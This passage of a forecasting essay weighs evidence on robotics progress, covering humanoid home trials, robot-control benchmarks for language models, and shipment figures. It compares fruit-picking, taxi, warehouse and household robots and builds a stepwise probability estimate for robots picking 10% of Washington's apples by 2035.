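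Brooks counts these services as driverless taxis anyway. He expects Waymo to operate in ten major cities by the end of 2026, up from five in 2025, but sees no way for it to reach 50 by the end of 2027.

Brooks's record is weak evidence of when the robots will arrive, because a "no earlier than" date is correct even if the event never happens. A good score mainly shows that he was right to reject earlier promises. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

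Brooks complained that humanoid demonstrations take place in "homes" that are really film sets, with wide walkways and no people around. This objection soon weakened. In September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, reported tests in 30 real homes that its robots had never entered. But the robots did only three chores, which falls far short of coping with the steps and clutter of almost any US home.

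### Goldberg's missing data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of two robot companies, is cautious for a different reason. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours, apparently in 2024 or 2025, that there is far less data for training robots than there was text for training language models.

A sentence is a series of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000, while a hand movement is a series of poses from a much larger set. An object in space has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and a hand with fingers has about 20. Each added degree of freedom multiplies the number of possible poses. If each one in the hand had only ten settings, the hand would have 10²⁰ poses.

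That argument alone doesn't explain why language came first. There are about 10⁸⁶ possible strings of 20 words, which is also far more than any model could be trained on. Language models still work because people use only a tiny share of those strings and have already put a huge number of useful ones online.

Goldberg's point about data is stronger. A robot needs examples that combine pictures and words with the control signals that moved the arm, and nobody had uploaded millions of those. Videos of people working are plentiful, but software has to work out how the hands moved and then convert that into movements for a different body. Goldberg therefore expected progress to need conventional engineering as well as data. He also feared that inflated promises would lead to disappointment and a collapse in funding.

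### The case for fast progress

Developers have since found ways to collect far more data. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained a general robot model on 100,000 hours of manipulation that people recorded without a robot in more than 1,700 settings. It then trained the model on a smaller set that included 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes. By comparison, the policies in the artificial orange-tree test learned from 100 demonstrations. Xiaomi (2026) reports that the error in the model's predicted movements fell steadily with more data and larger model sizes.

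Figure's data collection is larger still. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), reports the company's claim that Index, its library of human behaviour, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Figure would match Xiaomi's 100,000 hours in two days. It has also committed $3.5 billion worth of computing to training its models, 100 times what advanced.farm raised in its lifetime.

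The tests in the 30 homes are good evidence that such human recordings can help a robot, although Figure ran the tests itself. Figure trained two versions of its model on the same examples of tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, all collected outside those homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the version that had first learned from Index completed 56% of its trials, while the other completed 9%.

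General language models have improved even faster at controlling robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions of a gripper instead of leaving that to a specialised model. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Chong Zhang, a researcher at ETH Zurich, said that one large model might eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton was more sceptical because Astra reacts slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.

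Astra paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, while an average person picks an apple every two seconds. But a language model can also write a program in advance for the robot to run. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that programs researchers developed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on a two-armed robot, without using the model during the trials.

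AI could also speed up robotics research this way. Williams expects roboticists to use such models to build simulated environments and generate training data. For fruit-harvesting robots, that could partly make up for having only one harvest a year to test in. A team could try hundreds of grippers and picking motions in a simulated orchard over the winter, then test only the best in a real one. It would still need ripe apples to find out whether the simulation modeled stems and bruising correctly.

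Cheaper hardware would also help, and humanoid production could lower its price. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Fruit robots can use the same motors, hands and sensors, so they would cost less to build if that volume makes the parts cheaper. At $150,000 instead of $300,000, an apple robot could pay for itself in the Charlton model at three seconds per apple, even with five points of added damage.

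The shipments are weaker evidence that humanoids are doing useful work. Counterpoint puts more than 60% of them in entertainment, performance, research and data production, compared with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses, or about 4,000 robots in the last two combined. Some buyers are developers who use the robots to collect data for training robots.

Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100 humanoids in the same half-year (TechNode, 2026) and classed more than 70% of them under industrial and commercial uses (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*). The two firms may be classifying similar robots differently, since a humanoid rented out for shows could count as entertainment or as commercial.

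Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 robot shipments by 2030, and the research firm Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s, up from just over 13,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). These are forecasts of sales, so they could come true even if few of the robots replaced a worker.

### What robots could do by late 2026

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on real two-armed robots. Its 16 tasks include tying a knot, unfolding a T-shirt and tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2% two months later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. No earlier model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 attempts.

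| Robot or test | Task | Result | Hours and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| XDOF's two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 handling tasks, 30 trials each | 41.2% success | Separate trials |
| Two-armed robot, programs by Claude Opus 5.5 | Eight tasks, 30 trials each | 92.1% success | Separate trials, with no live guidance from the model |
| Figure humanoids | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% success | A single safety intervention counted as failure |
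| Figure humanoids, May 2026 livestream | Sorting packages at the company's headquarters | More than 30,000 packages | 24 hours; Figure said the robots worked autonomously |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch | Unloading boxes for customers | About 800,000 a week for the whole fleet | Hours between interventions not published |

Figure's 56% success rate reflects a stricter standard than most fruit-picking scores. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the robot made 420 attempts and earned no partial credit. To pass the tidying test, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. If each toy were an independent attempt, putting away 14 in a row 56% of the time would require about 96% success on each.

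The livestream is the longest continuous run in the table, but it lasted only one day of the roughly 90 in an apple harvest. The task was also narrow, and the robots paused and made occasional errors.

The best models still fail harder tests. In simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, with perfect scores on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine, Artificial Analysis found. In a new Chinese test, set in real workplaces with jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

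No one knows how fast these scores will rise. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. On this index, the odds that the best system would outscore a leading 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. In one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

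Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of these tasks, taking three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower pace, it will finish about a quarter. The faster trend is based largely on two models released eight days apart, which together raised the odds of success fivefold, so extending it by a year is speculative. Even $12 per task would be 300 times the 4 cents per apple that a platform crew costs, although the test's tasks take much longer than picking one apple.

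### Do errors about software carry over to machines?

Most forecasts of fruit-harvesting robots were too optimistic, but recent AI forecasters have underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

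According to Todd, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their six-month promises to mean six to 18 months would have been about right. But Batkin promised an orange-picking robot within about three years, and 19 years later growers in Florida and California still don't routinely use one.

Todd's comparison mostly uses benchmark scores and revenue, and none of its measures concerns robots. Software companies can copy a better model to every customer on the day they release it. A robot company has to build each machine, deliver it and keep it running, and better software doesn't speed up a slow arm. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so even in software, rapid gains in ability don't immediately transform the economy.

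The underestimates do carry over to a robot's software. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding skill and robot control, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone who underestimated AI's coding therefore probably underestimated its ability to control a robot too. When forecasting an arrival date, it makes sense to shorten the time allowed for perception, planning and programming much more than the time for manufacturing, field tests and orders.

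### Four jobs compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. The figures for redesigns assume four months for each one, as in the earlier harvest calendar.

| Feature | Fruit picking | Driverless taxis | Warehouse picking | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Low, since bruised fruit sells for much less | Very low for crashes, moderate for delays | High for sturdy boxes, lower for loose or fragile goods | Low around people and breakable things |
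| Cost of the human alternative | 2–4 cents an apple | A driver's pay for the whole shift | Hourly pay all year | Often nothing, because people do their own chores |
| Control over the surroundings | Partial, after years of training trees | Little on the street, but companies choose where to operate | High | Very little |
| Large redesigns tested a year | 1 per region outdoors, 3 in greenhouses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
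| Market size | Small and divided by crop | Large | Large | Potentially the largest |
| Need for human backup | A crew for the fruit left behind, and often an operator | Remote staff and roadside help | Workers already on site | Remote staff, or the householder |

Warehouse picking is the least like fruit picking. Boxes have flat sides and don't bruise, the building keeps out sun and rain, and the robot can earn money all year. Forecasts for fruit-picking robots that failed because of bruising or a short season are therefore little reason to doubt a forecast for warehouse robots. The warehouse robot Stretch has moved millions of boxes, which is consistent with this.

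Household robots face many of the same problems as fruit-picking robots. They must handle soft, partly hidden objects in cluttered places that nobody arranged for them, and they compete with cheap labour. But developers can test them all year rather than only at harvest time, and they have attracted much more investment because a successful one could sell in far greater numbers than any apple picker. I therefore expect them to improve faster than orchard robots have, but the first commercial models may still need a lot of remote help.

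Driverless taxis resemble fruit-harvesting robots mainly in needing backup. They don't have to handle anything except their own doors, so their success or failure is weak evidence about how well robot hands will work.

### Which lessons transfer

Each step in a job lowers a robot's chance of finishing the whole job. If a robot completes each household chore 56% of the time, it will complete three in a row only 18% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. A forecast for a household robot should therefore start from how often it completes whole jobs, just as a forecast for an apple robot should start from the share of the crop it picks.

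The cost of human backup matters as much for other robots as it does in the apple model. For a taxi or household robot, that cost depends on how many machines one remote worker can supervise. A forecast that leaves this out could be badly wrong about profit even if the robot works.

A new robot also has to beat the best alternative, which may be another robot. Apple-picking robots had to compete with crews on platforms, and a warehouse humanoid has to compete with simpler machines such as Stretch. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The trials will be most useful if they compare the humanoids with other machines as well as with people.

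Some of the fruit robots' delays came from the crops themselves, which are harvested once a year and can take three years to bear fruit after planting. Robots in warehouses face neither delay, so a forecaster who applied the fruit robots' full decades of delay to humanoids would be including delays that don't apply there.

### A forecasting procedure

These lessons suggest six steps for a dated forecast:

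1. Define the event precisely enough for a stranger to check it.
2. Separate what the robot can do from what customers pay it to do.
3. Start from a base rate.
4. List the conditions that have to hold, and estimate the chance of each one given those before it.
5. Adjust for what has changed since the base rate's cases.
6. Name the signs that would change the estimate.

Many forecasts are worded too vaguely to test. *Moravec's Paradox for Ag Robotics* reports that in 2021 the growers' association Western Growers expected significant advances in harvest automation within three to five years. The five years are now up, and almost any result could count as a significant advance. Metaculus' question *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* is clearer because it specifies an arbitrary kitchen and a deadline of 2030, but it covers only ability, so a robot could meet the criteria and still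 cost too much for any restaurant.

### Will robots pick 10% of Washington's apples by 2035?

Suppose we are forecasting whether robots will pick at least 10% of Washington's fresh-market apples by weight, for paying growers, in at least one harvest through 2035. A person may supervise a machine but may not steer it to each apple. Nobody publishes this share now, so the state's research commission or a similar body would have to estimate it.

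Washington's harvest takes 40,000 to 50,000 workers, so picking a tenth of it takes 4,000 to 5,000. At advanced.farm's claimed 2,500 apples an hour, a robot does the work of 1.4 average pickers, so replacing those workers would take about 2,900 to 3,600 robots. At the 6,480 apples an hour in the Charlton model, it would take 1,100 to 1,400. Fewer would be needed if the robots worked longer days than people. At $300,000 each, the fleet would cost between $330 million and $1.1 billion.

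Engineers have worked on robotic fruit picking for 58 years, counting from 1968, and robots have never picked a tenth of the state's apples. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a base rate of 13% for reaching that share within the nine remaining harvests. A version of the rule that assumes a lower chance of success in the first year gives 6%.

The next table breaks the event into four conditions. The estimates on the left are based on the fruit record alone, those in the middle allow for the robot progress of 2025 and 2026, and those on the right assume that roughly the recent pace continues.

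| Condition, given those above it | Fruit record alone | Central estimate | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a robot collects at least 70% of the apples in prepared orchards, with damage close to that of people | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| It costs less per apple than a crew on a platform | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Its makers can pay for and build more than 1,000 machines | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Growers use enough of them to reach 10% by 2035 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
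| All four | 4% | 20% | 51% |

The first condition gets the largest adjustment because better robot control affects it most directly. In 2024, advanced.farm's robot collected 30 to 45% of the apples, and four harvests remain before the end of 2030. A general robot model could help developers make more progress with each of those harvests.

Forecasts need a smaller adjustment for cost. advanced.farm's robot would have cost nearly as much per apple as a platform crew, even before counting fuel, repairs and damage. Doubling its speed would nearly halve that cost, but lower farm wages or better platforms could reduce its advantage over crews.

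Funding is a separate condition because projects with promising machines have run out of money before. Investment in humanoids could lower the price of parts for harvesting robots, or it could divert money from robots built for a crop with one harvest a year.

The last condition depends on how fast growers buy the robots. If 20 machines were at work in 2029, the fleet would have to nearly double every year to reach 1,100 by 2035. Tomato growers adopted harvesters faster than that in the 1960s, when they had a good machine and had lost their workers, but shakers were never used on as much as 8% of Florida's orange land. If each robot picks 60% of the fruit where it works, the robots would also need access to about a sixth of the state's apple crop, on trees they can reach.

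A reasonable forecast is therefore about 20%, with a range from 4 to 51%. The range is wide because fast progress in AI would make the conditions more likely together, by improving the robots, attracting investors and reassuring growers. The central figure is above the base rate because Laplace's rule does not account for such progress. Another forecaster could defend different percentages, but would have to say which condition they disagreed about.

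Some signs would justify a large change before 2035:

- If growers pay for 20 or more machines in 2029 after a full season in which the robots cost less than platform crews, the first two conditions have largely been met and the estimate should rise to about 40%.
- If a general-purpose robot learns to pick a new variety within days, at three seconds an apple or less and with little damage, the first condition becomes close to certain.
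- If no Washington grower is paying for routine robotic picking by the end of the 2030 harvest, the estimate should fall below 5%. A fleet of 20 machines in 2031 would then have to almost triple every year.
- If scores on real robots stop rising for two years, the left-hand column becomes the better guide.
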